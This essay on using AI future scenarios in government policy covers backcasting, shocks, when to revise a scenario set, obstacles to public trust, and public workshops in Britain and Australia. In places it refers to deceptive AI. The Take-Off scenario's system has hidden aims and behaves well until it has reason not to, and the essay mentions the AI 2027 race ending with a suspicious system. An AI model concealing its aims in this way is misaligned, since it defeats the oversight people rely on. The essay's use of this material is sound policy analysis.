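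Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes backcasting as choosing a desirable scenario and working back from it. The official guidance also lets a team write its own vision or list outcomes it wants in every scenario. These options matter because none of the five scenarios includes the policies that would improve it.

For the scan policy, the team could proceed like this:

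1. Describe the outcome. In 2030 every hospital can switch off its scan-reading AI and treat urgent patients safely for two days.
2. Work back from it. By 2029 every hospital has practised this. By 2028 contracts and staff rotas allow it. In 2027 the department finds out which hospitals depend on which systems.
3. Sort the steps by who controls them. The department can pay for the practice days, but it can only try to influence how an American company designs its product.
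4. Look for steps that would help in several scenarios, and start with those.

Working backwards also shows when it is too late to choose an option. Specialist training in radiology takes about five years in the UK, so a doctor who starts in 2027 will not finish by 2030. The plan therefore has to rely on keeping people who are already qualified or in training.

In the third exercise, the team adds a sudden event to a scenario and asks what it would do. The Government Office for Science distinguishes three types of shock: a policy that fails, a trend that stops, and an unexpected event. Its example of a failed policy is a safety check that does not work because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every use. Its example of an unexpected event is worldwide support for safety standards, a reminder that a plan can also be too pessimistic to take advantage of an opportunity.

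For the scan policy, a team could suppose that the American supplier withdraws access within a week. In Augmented Growth, this might be only a nuisance, because hospitals could switch to another company. In Transformation Economy, it could be an emergency, because there may be only one other company, and the supplier's other customers will all be turning to it too. The withdrawal may also change which world is developing, since it could push Britain to invest in open models.

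A policy can have the same effect, so the guidance includes a question about whether a proposal makes some scenarios more likely. For example, a national contract with one dominant American company might pass a stress test in the Transformation Economy scenario but also make that scenario slightly more likely. Stress-testing alone would miss this second effect because it treats the scenario as fixed.

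### Warnings that change the outcome

A published scenario can also change the future it describes. If officials read *AI 2027* and make sure that a real committee would stop a suspicious system, the race ending becomes less likely. The prediction would then look wrong because people had acted on it. *AI 2027* itself expresses the hope that it will not come true.

This makes it hard to judge a warning afterwards. Suppose that, without a warning, a disaster has a 20% chance. The warning has a 50% chance of making people act, and action prevents 80% of the disasters that would otherwise happen. The chance of disaster falls by

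0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 8 percentage points

to 12%. That is a very valuable warning. Yet if no disaster happens, the chance that the warning prevented one is only 8/88, or about 9%, because in most cases there would have been no disaster anyway. Critics cannot fairly call the warning foolish because nothing happened, and its authors cannot fairly claim that they saved everyone.

The AI Futures Project dealt with part of this problem in August 2026. It had never been clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. The group now states that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would not count as a failed forecast. This makes the forecasts more coherent but harder to check, because people will disagree about how fast AI could have progressed. It also makes them less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen.

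Scenarios can also encourage what they describe. An official who reads that a Chinese company is two months behind may decide that the United States must go faster, which is the argument that wins the vote in the race ending. The authors firmly deny mixing prediction with recommendation in the hope of making their story come true, but a reader can still take the race from the first half of the story and ignore the ending. Scenarios may also affect AI systems more directly. If these systems can pick up harmful patterns from their training data, stories about deceptive AI could supply some of those patterns, although developers can filter such text out.

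The Foresight Institute hopes concrete descriptions will have a similar but beneficial effect, widening the range of futures people consider worth pursuing. It is hard to say which effect is strongest in practice. A writer can reduce the risk by showing how a race could end in agreement as well as in victory or disaster, and by naming decisions that readers could make.

### When events overtake a set

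Parts of the British scenarios of June 2026 already need revision. In its evidence on capability, the Government Office for Science says the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, but the figures in its introduction imply about every three. In November 2026 METR, which makes these measurements, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

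METR also found that public models could complete, in half of attempts, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. In the slowest British trajectory, AI systems in 2030 complete tasks in software and similar fields that would take an experienced person days. By METR's measure, public models reached that level about four years earlier.

Recent progress also casts doubt on the middle trajectory, in which AI systems in 2030 do tasks that would take a person a month (about 160 working hours) or longer. Getting there from 27 hours takes about 2.6 doublings. At METR's rate, AI would get there in August 2027, and even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would do so in May 2028. METR's tasks are largely about software and have answers that are easy to check, whereas the British trajectory covers most of what a remote worker does. If AI could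 do month-long software tasks in 2027, that would therefore not mean that the whole middle trajectory had arrived, but the ability to do such tasks would no longer distinguish that trajectory from a slow one.

Mathematics is a harder test for Slow Burn, because in that scenario AI is still limited at producing novel insights in 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that a mathematician disputes where the method came from, so the result is weaker evidence of original thinking than it first appears.

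Other results are clearer. In November an AI system proved a long-open conjecture about quantum computers, and human experts have since worked through and understood the proof, according to Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026). On 2 December Anthropic published its model's answer to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in pure mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that the model constructed a counterexample and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version. It is hard to call this anything but a novel insight.

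In mathematics, then, Slow Burn's description of 2030 is already out of date. The British authors list software, cybersecurity and optimisation as fields where AI outperforms experts in the slow trajectory, and mention mathematics only in the faster one. They could fairly defend their general idea by replying that a computer can check a proof and that they always expected AI to do best where answers are easy to verify, but this would not defend their wording.

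The rest of Slow Burn remains more plausible. A proof does not show that AI can negotiate a treaty or decide what a hospital should value. Law, public opposition and slow organisations could still limit the use of AI, however good it is at mathematics. The most plausible replacement may be a scenario in which AI solves famous problems but most hospitals and small firms use it cautiously. This would also add a combination the set lacks, very capable AI with low adoption.

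### When to revise

Not every surprise requires a new set of scenarios. A sensible response depends on what has changed:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A trend speeds up or slows down | Update the evidence and dates, and check whether the stories still differ |
| Reality passes the lowest outcome for 2030 | Raise the lower limit and rewrite the stories that used it |
| A branch point passes | Drop the path not taken and look for the next decision |
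| The government adopts a policy | Add it to the starting point of every policy-off story |

By this standard, the British scenarios need a new lower limit for AI capability now, but their stories about jobs and international rivalry probably don't need revising yet.

The Government Office for Science wants departments to share one baseline, which they cannot do if it changes every few months. Frequent revisions would also require the health department to repeat interviews and rewrite its own versions. Short, dated corrections would avoid many of these problems if the office kept the scenario names and said clearly which parts had changed.

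Writers can also change one assumption in an existing scenario and see how much of it still holds. After several American companies turned out to be close together in AI development, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changed the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, by giving OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. This takes much less work than writing a new scenario, and it shows readers which events depend on that assumption.

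A fixed review date is also useful, because people who have built plans on a scenario may be slow to admit that it is out of date. The AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter, although its second update came late. Scenarios need not change that often, but GO-Science's interval in Britain looks too long. It dated its first set of scenarios January 2024, warned that parts might soon be out of date, published the set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026, 29 months after the date on it. The length of tasks AI can complete grows about 18-fold in that time if it doubles every seven months, and more than 250-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. If the next edition takes as long, it will appear in November 2028, about two years before the scenarios end.

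## Using scenarios to find obstacles to trust

A policy can pass a stress test in every scenario and still fail because people refuse to rely on the system it provides. Officials can use the same scenarios to anticipate these refusals. Deciding which refusals to overcome is harder, because some protect people from systems that do not deserve their trust.

### Four questions for each story

A team can read any scenario for obstacles to trust by asking:

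1. Who has to rely on the system?
2. What would make them stop?
3. Would they be right to stop?
4. Who could remove the reason?

The team then compares its answers across the whole set and notes which obstacles recur.

Suppose a council uses AI to decide applications for housing support. Both the applicant and the caseworker who signs the decision rely on it. An applicant who loses trust in it can't stop using it without giving up the money, but may phone the office about every letter or appeal every refusal. A caseworker who loses trust in it may quietly redo the sums by hand. A count of users would not show either reaction.

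The third question has to come before the fourth. If applicants distrust the system because it wrongly turns down disabled people, the council has to fix the system. If they have confused it with a failed system in another town, an explanation may be enough. A reassuring leaflet might raise trust in both cases, but it would do harm in the first.

The British scenarios of 2026 do not include this exercise, so the answers here are an interpretation of the stories, with one example for each.

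| Scenario | Who must rely on what | What would make them stop | Would they be right? | Who could remove the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Voters, on news they see online | Convincing fakes of major events | Yes | Platforms, broadcasters and election authorities, in part |
| Open Frontier | Firms and hospitals, on networked services | Outages and frequent cyberattacks | Yes, because attackers are generally ahead | Nobody alone, though operators can keep backups |
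| Augmented Growth | Patients, on AI diagnosis and treatment plans | A failure that staff cannot cope with | Partly: the AI is mostly secure, but staff are losing skills | Hospitals, by practising without AI |
| Transformation Economy | Firms and public services, on two American suppliers | Losing access in a political dispute | Yes | Government and large buyers, by paying for alternatives |
| Take-Off | Officials, on advice they struggle to understand | The leaked memo and the odd incidents | Yes, more than they know | Only the people running the American partnership |

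The next table covers seven obstacles. "Major" means the obstacle is serious and largely unsolved in the story, and "some" means it is limited or under control. A dash means the story does not present it as a problem. Insecurity here means attacks, theft and hijacking by outsiders.

| Obstacle | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
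| Opaque reasoning | – | – | Some | Some | Major |
| Synthetic media | Major | Major | – | – | – |
| Malfunctions | Some | Major | Some | – | Some |
| Insecurity | Some | Major | Some | Major | Major |
| Job loss | Some | Some | Some | Major | Major |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | – | Some | Some | Major | Major |
| Unclear responsibility | Some | Major | Some | Major | Major |

Insecurity, job loss and unclear responsibility appear in all five stories. The writers had to cover security and labour displacement each time because both are among the six British uncertainties. The recurrence of unclear responsibility is more informative, since they were not required to include it.

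Responsibility becomes unclear in a different way in each scenario. In Slow Burn, worries about legal liability hold organisations back. In Open Frontier, anyone may have altered the model that failed, and Western rules have little influence on the leading Chinese suppliers. In Augmented Growth, nobody can confirm that every country follows the shared safety standards. In Transformation Economy, firms knowingly take legal risks to keep up with competitors, while AI agents carry out whole projects. In Take-Off, a person signs each important decision without understanding it, so the person who can be blamed didn't really make the decision.

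A department cannot fix all of this, but it can name the person who is responsible for each of its own AI systems and has the authority to switch it off. That would take little effort and would help in all five scenarios.

Readers should treat the dashes with more caution. Synthetic media appears only in the two stories where AI progress slows, but faster progress is unlikely to make fakes less convincing. The faster stories probably leave it out because their writers had more pressing things to cover. A team should try to fill in each dash before concluding that an obstacle is rare.

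Job loss also differs from the other obstacles because it can make people hostile to a system that works perfectly, and more testing would not win those people over. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a 2023 GO-Science story, the public objects to unemployment and poverty more than to unsafe technology.

### Heavy use without trust

Adoption is a poor measure of trust in these scenarios. Take-Off has high adoption despite mass protests against AI, while Slow Burn has the lowest adoption score but far more secure AI. Judged by adoption alone, people would seem to trust Take-Off's AI, which has hidden aims, much more than the fairly safe AI in Slow Burn.

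People use systems they distrust when refusing would harm them too much, as firms and governments do in Take-Off. The Government Office for Science makes this harder to see by combining public trust, how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it into a single uncertainty about adoption. A single score can't show when these move in opposite directions. The office says trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, which is plausible where people have a choice, as when a patient can either see a doctor or use a chatbot.

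Some evidence suggests that people use AI today without trusting it much. Everyone in Rainie and Husser's survey uses AI for social or emotional purposes, but fewer than half had a lot of trust or complete trust in its information and advice.

To find out whether people trust a service, a ministry should look at what they do when refusing is easy. The share of people who choose an AI over a human adviser is some evidence of trust if both answer within an hour, but it mostly reflects the wait if the human adviser has a three-week waiting list.

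### Obstacles worth keeping

In Transformation Economy, people trust AI because it rarely makes errors. Much of that trust is deserved for individual tasks, but it is also how people passively lose control. An official who tried to remove every obstacle to trust would speed up that loss.

Some obstacles in the stories are useful. Legal liability makes a firm think before it lets an AI agent move money. Public opposition in Slow Burn keeps AI out of some uses in criminal justice and healthcare. In Augmented Growth, social and legal considerations keep people involved in most tasks. AI is secure in both scenarios, but this does not prove that the restrictions made it secure, because the scores were chosen as part of each scenario.

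For routine decisions, it is possible to calculate when a system deserves less checking. A check is worth its cost when

error rate > cost of a check ÷ (harm from an error × share of errors that checking catches)

Suppose a check on a housing application costs £2 and catches 80% of errors, and each error does £500 of harm. Checking prevents more harm than it costs when the error rate is above 2 ÷ (500 × 0.8), or 0.5%. With 10,000 applications and an error rate of 2%, checking everything costs £20,000 and prevents £80,000 of harm. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the same checks prevent only £4,000 of harm, and the council could sensibly move to spot checks.

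A system can work badly for one group even when its average error rate is low. If all ten remaining errors fall on 500 disabled applicants, the error rate for that group is still 2%, and the council should keep checking all their cases.

The calculation also assumes that past errors predict future ones. The system in Take-Off would pass easily, because it makes almost no mistakes and behaves well until it has a reason not to. Critical systems therefore need a safeguard that does not depend on the AI's good record, such as the ability to run the service without AI.

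Keeping an obstacle to trust too long does harm as well. The Government Office for Science cites a study in which people accepted self-driving vehicles only if they were much safer than ordinary ones. If self-driving vehicles were already somewhat safer, delaying their use until they were much safer would lead to deaths they could have prevented. An obstacle should stay as long as the reason for it is sound, and somebody has to keep checking whether it is.

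### What 32 members of the public thought

GO-Science commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss the 2023 scenarios with members of the public. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, supported the work. Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each attended two workshops.

In the first workshop, held in person, participants talked about what they already knew and compared the importance of safety, capability, use and constraints. Safety meant how likely a system was to make mistakes and how open it was to misuse. Constraints meant anything that could slow AI down, including laws and regulations, which the organisers included so that people could discuss them. Participants then worked through summaries of the five scenarios, discussed the opportunities, risks and plausibility of each, and returned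 to the four factors.

In the second workshop, held online, participants reviewed the researchers' conclusions from the first and could correct them. They then chose the most important risks and opportunities and discussed who should do what about them.

| 2023 scenario | How plausible participants found it | Main risk they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible; some thought it was already starting | Serious accidents and misuse |
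| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, including the backlash, though a few expected only teething problems | Job losses and inequality |
| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible if the government regulates badly | Fraud and misuse on a scale that is hard to police |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Mixed; some found it quite plausible because AI was moving so fast | Loss of human autonomy |
| AI Disappoints | Divided: earlier hypes had come to nothing, but society keeps pushing for the next big thing | Wasted resources |

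The experts GO-Science consulted were also divided about Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. Some thought a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was implausible, while others thought the scenario was plausible enough to plan for.

Participants preferred AI Disappoints, which did not frighten them and avoided the main risks of the other stories. One said that in this world "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Some were content to waste money on AI if doing so avoided danger, while others wanted to relax the restrictions a little to get more of the benefits.

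Technical safety alone cannot explain this preference. GO-Science gave AI Disappoints a 4 for safety and AI Disrupts the Workforce a 5, but participants associated the second scenario with unemployment and unrest. They apparently wanted their lives to be safe as well as AI systems that worked as expected.

Participants worked from summaries, and the full version of AI Disappoints is less comforting. In it, some companies avoid telling customers that their products use AI, in case it hurts sales. By 2030, AI is spreading quietly through online services with little scrutiny, and it makes online addiction and polarisation worse. Participants' preference for this scenario therefore does not mean they would accept hidden AI.

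They put safety first to protect people and businesses, and one argued that people would trust AI if it were safe. They also feared that more useful AI would be easier for criminals to get hold of. They thought safety measures should come before new capabilities, with wider use following slowly, though they still wanted AI to become useful. Many saw constraints as a way to achieve safety rather than as a drawback.

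Participants expected the government and regulators to make AI safe and protect jobs, because they doubted that businesses would do so on their own. They wanted organisations to follow the rules, behave ethically and be open about what they do. They also thought individuals should learn about AI, with help from schools and universities.

GO-Science acknowledges that the study was smaller and quicker than it should have been. Even a random sample of 32 people would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. These participants were not randomly selected, and they influenced one another in discussion. The findings show which reasons people give, but not how common those reasons are in Britain.

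The scenarios were also designed to emphasise risk. The facilitators said so at the start and again during the session, but this warning did not remove the effect of the five gloomy stories. However, the stories cannot fully explain the participants' concern, since participants expressed more concern than excitement before they saw them.

Another weakness is that people in a workshop can say "safety first" without giving anything up. It would have been more revealing to ask whether they would wait three more years for an AI cancer test so that researchers could check it further.

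### Starting from trust in Australia

Australian officials started with trust in public services and then asked how AI might affect it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?* (2023) was the first in a series of briefings on long-term questions. The department's background paper, *Summary of insights from the stakeholder engagement and future scenarios workshops*, explains how the team worked.

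The workshops involved 91 people from community organisations, the public service, universities and industry. The team gave priority to groups representing women and people in vulnerable situations, because distrust of public services is higher among women and among First Nations, regional, unemployed and disabled Australians. Consulting these groups is a good way to find obstacles, although the head of a charity may describe them differently than its clients would.

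Community representatives named five things that make a public service trustworthy: integrity, empathy, competence, human contact and oversight, and a lasting relationship with the community. A more accurate AI system would directly improve only competence.

The team then wrote four scenarios that it openly called "caricatures", meant to provoke a reaction. At least two separate groups discussed each one.

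In the first scenario, people can let the government build a digital twin of them from their phone, search history and heart rate, and the twin claims benefits on their behalf. They can opt out later, but the AI keeps what it has learned from their data. Participants saw the appeal of telling the government their story only once. They also wanted to be able to correct their data and have the government forget it, and they noticed that having a single way into every service creates a single point of failure.

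In another scenario, climate disasters take up most public servants' time, so AI handles passports, taxes and disability support. People prove who they are with their voice, face or breath. Anyone who refuses can apply for an appointment with a human but has to wait for it. Participants agreed that disaster victims should come first, but not that people who prefer a human should get slower service.

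This scenario shows how a government could mistake use for trust. Nearly everyone in it would probably use the AI service, because the alternative is a long queue. An official looking at the usage figures would consider the service a great success.

In the third scenario, wearable devices predict illness, and the media call for higher health charges for people who withhold their data. Participants thought it coercive to make access to services depend on accepting the technology. They also expected impersonal, automated services to reduce trust further among First Nations communities. In the fourth, private companies use their AI models to match people to public services. Participants doubted that companies would use data only for stated purposes, and worried about data leaving Australian jurisdiction. They preferred the government to build its own AI, or at least to hold companies to the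 same standards as itself.

Some of these concerns recur because the team deliberately gave all four scenarios a risk of bias, a role for private companies and a reliance on personal data. But participants had already raised bias and personal data before the team wrote the scenarios, which makes those two findings more convincing.

The Australian scenarios contain no AI system with hidden aims, so they are of little use for studying active loss of control. But they show much better than the British ones how a working system can lose people's trust by punishing those who decline to use it. A team could combine the two by asking, for each British scenario, what happens to someone who declines to use the system.

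A later British exercise supports part of the Australian result. In September 2024 ai@cam, a University of Cambridge programme, helped run workshops in Liverpool and Cambridge, where 40 members of the public discussed AI in policing, education, health and energy. Their recommendations included keeping human contact in public services, using AI to support human decisions rather than replace them, and having independent regulators with enforcement powers. This group was also small, but its recommendations suggest that the wish for human involvement is not limited to Australia or to people who have just read alarming scenarios.

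### Earlier scenarios about trust

In 2018 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and CNA, an American research organisation, wrote four scenarios about cybersecurity in 2025. One of them, "Trust us", begins after digital insecurity has almost destroyed the internet economy. Companies hand their security to SafetyNet, an AI network that finds intruders and repairs weaknesses as they appear. People can then choose between the old internet, which is less secure but more private, and SafetyNet, which is secure but heavily monitored.

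In this story, removing one obstacle to trust creates another. People who feared criminals now have reason to fear surveillance, and a large part of the economy relies on one AI system for protection. A team that lists obstacles separately, as in the tables above, can easily miss this connection. The team should also ask what new reasons for distrust each remedy would create.

In *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, Merrill and Weber (2025) compared the scenarios with what had happened. The scenario writers had correctly expected sudden jumps in AI and foreseen that governments would treat chips and AI as strategic assets. They had named digital identity as an area of conflict but underestimated how far synthetic media would undermine even video evidence.

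Their worst mistake was to miss the rise of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. It spread mainly because criminals found a better business model, renting their tools to other criminals, rather than through a technical advance. Merrill and Weber call the miss unacceptable and blame it on their focus on technology over economic incentives. Because they were judging their own project, this admission is more credible than their praise.

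This suggests a fifth question for the procedure: who could make money by abusing people's reliance on the system? In Slow Burn, the British story mentions hostile states in connection with synthetic media. Asking this question would also bring in a fraudster who rents a cloned voice by the hour to call people's grandparents.

*Trust Fails*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, opens by observing that technology has helped raise trust around the world, since people can now buy from sellers anywhere online. This trust is between strangers, and a digital system only makes it possible. An obstacle such as synthetic media could therefore hurt an honest seller who uses no AI, because buyers could no longer tell the seller from an impostor.

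CSIS drafted the story and then added experts' comments, including other ways it could turn out. Other teams could easily do the same. Readers can see where a specialist would have taken the story differently, whereas the British and Australian teams settled most such differences before they published.

### Checking the obstacles against what people say

A team's list of obstacles may reflect its own worries, so the team needs to compare the list with what other people say. The table makes this comparison for the seven obstacles and adds personal data, which barely features in the British stories except as material for training AI. The last column combines the Government Office for Science's summary of British opinion surveys from 2024 and 2025 with two results that Merrill and Weber report from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*.

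| Obstacle | British workshops, 2023 | Australian workshops | Surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque reasoning | Distrust of how companies develop and test AI | "Black box" decisions and lack of transparency | – |
| Synthetic media | – | Difficulty telling humans from AI | Misinformation worries the British public |
| Malfunctions | AI fails after people have lost the skills to manage without it | A single point of failure | – |
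| Insecurity | Fraud, cyberattacks and terrorism | Theft of voices and personal data | 47% of organisations name attackers' use of generative AI as their main concern |
| Job loss | A leading concern | – | Worries the British public |
| Dependence on foreign suppliers | – | Data leaving Australian jurisdiction | 54% of large organisations name supply chains as the greatest barrier to cyber resilience |
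| Unclear responsibility | Government and regulators should take charge | Experts want to know who answers for AI decisions | Strong British support for regulation |
| Personal data | Misuse and loss of privacy | Central to most discussions | – |

Every obstacle on the list has some outside support. A dash in the last column means only that these results do not cover that obstacle. The supply-chain figure matches its obstacle only loosely, since a weak supplier may be British. Both of the Forum's percentages describe organisations, whose worries may be quite different from their customers'. The clearest lesson is that a British team should add personal data to its list.

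Surveys are hard to compare because researchers ask different questions. Rainie and Husser asked about trust in AI's information and advice, the MIT Media Lab about AI's influence on people's own lives, and SSRS about how AI would change human abilities. The mostly positive answers to the MIT Media Lab do not contradict the pessimistic answers to SSRS, because someone can enjoy using a chatbot, doubt its advice and fear for the next generation.

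None of the three questions measures trust as willingness to rely on a system for a particular purpose. For the housing example, a better question would be: "If an AI system turned down your application, would you accept the decision without asking a person to check it?" Researchers could ask half the respondents about a system with a good record and half about one with a poor record. If both halves gave the same answers, their trust would depend little on whether the system deserved it.

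In surveys for its 2023 briefing, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found that people's trust depended partly on whether the service had been efficient, timely and reliable. An AI system that answers quickly could therefore gain trust before anyone knows whether its answers are right.

Knowledge of AI may also affect trust. Hirdaramani reports that the Australian briefing cites a study in which people who understood AI better were more likely to trust the government's use of it. People who already like the technology may be more likely to learn about it, so this finding doesn't show that lessons about AI raise trust. Such lessons shouldn't aim to raise trust either, because someone who learns how a poor system works ought to trust it less.

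### Has any exercise changed a decision?

The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its scenarios widely and that they are in regular demand. This shows that officials find them useful, but the office does not name a policy that changed because of them. Its health case study describes how staff used interviews to revise the scenarios, but does not show the scenarios leading to a change in policy.

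The other accounts do not establish whether scenarios influence decisions either. Merrill and Weber examine whether the Berkeley scenarios were accurate, not whether anyone acted on them. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says its briefings are meant to inform later decisions and make no recommendations, which makes any influence hard to trace. It has since begun another briefing, on the future of government services, so the first presumably seemed worthwhile. The NASA case offers stronger evidence, but the account comes from an insider, and the partnerships that seemed to follow from the scenarios might have formed anyway.

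There is no better evidence on trust. The British and Australian teams did not report whether taking part made people more or less trusting. The British workshops could have provided a small test of this, because participants considered their priorities both before and after reading the scenarios, but GO-Science did not report the two rounds separately.

Better evidence would not be expensive to collect. Before and after a workshop, each team could write down its plan, its budget and the event that would make it change course. A colleague could check a year later which changes had lasted. If 12 teams wanted the workshop, the organisers could pick six at random to go first and compare their plans with those of the six still waiting. Twelve teams are too few to detect a small effect, but the exercise would at least produce a list of changed decisions, and the British office has not published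 such a list.

To assess a workshop's effect on trust, the organisers would need to measure whether participants had become better at telling good systems from bad ones. Suppose that, before the workshop, 60% of participants would rely on a well-tested system and 60% on a badly tested one. Afterwards, the figures are 70% and 30%. Organisers who hoped to raise average trust would record a failure, because it fell from 60% to 50%, although the participants now judge both systems better.
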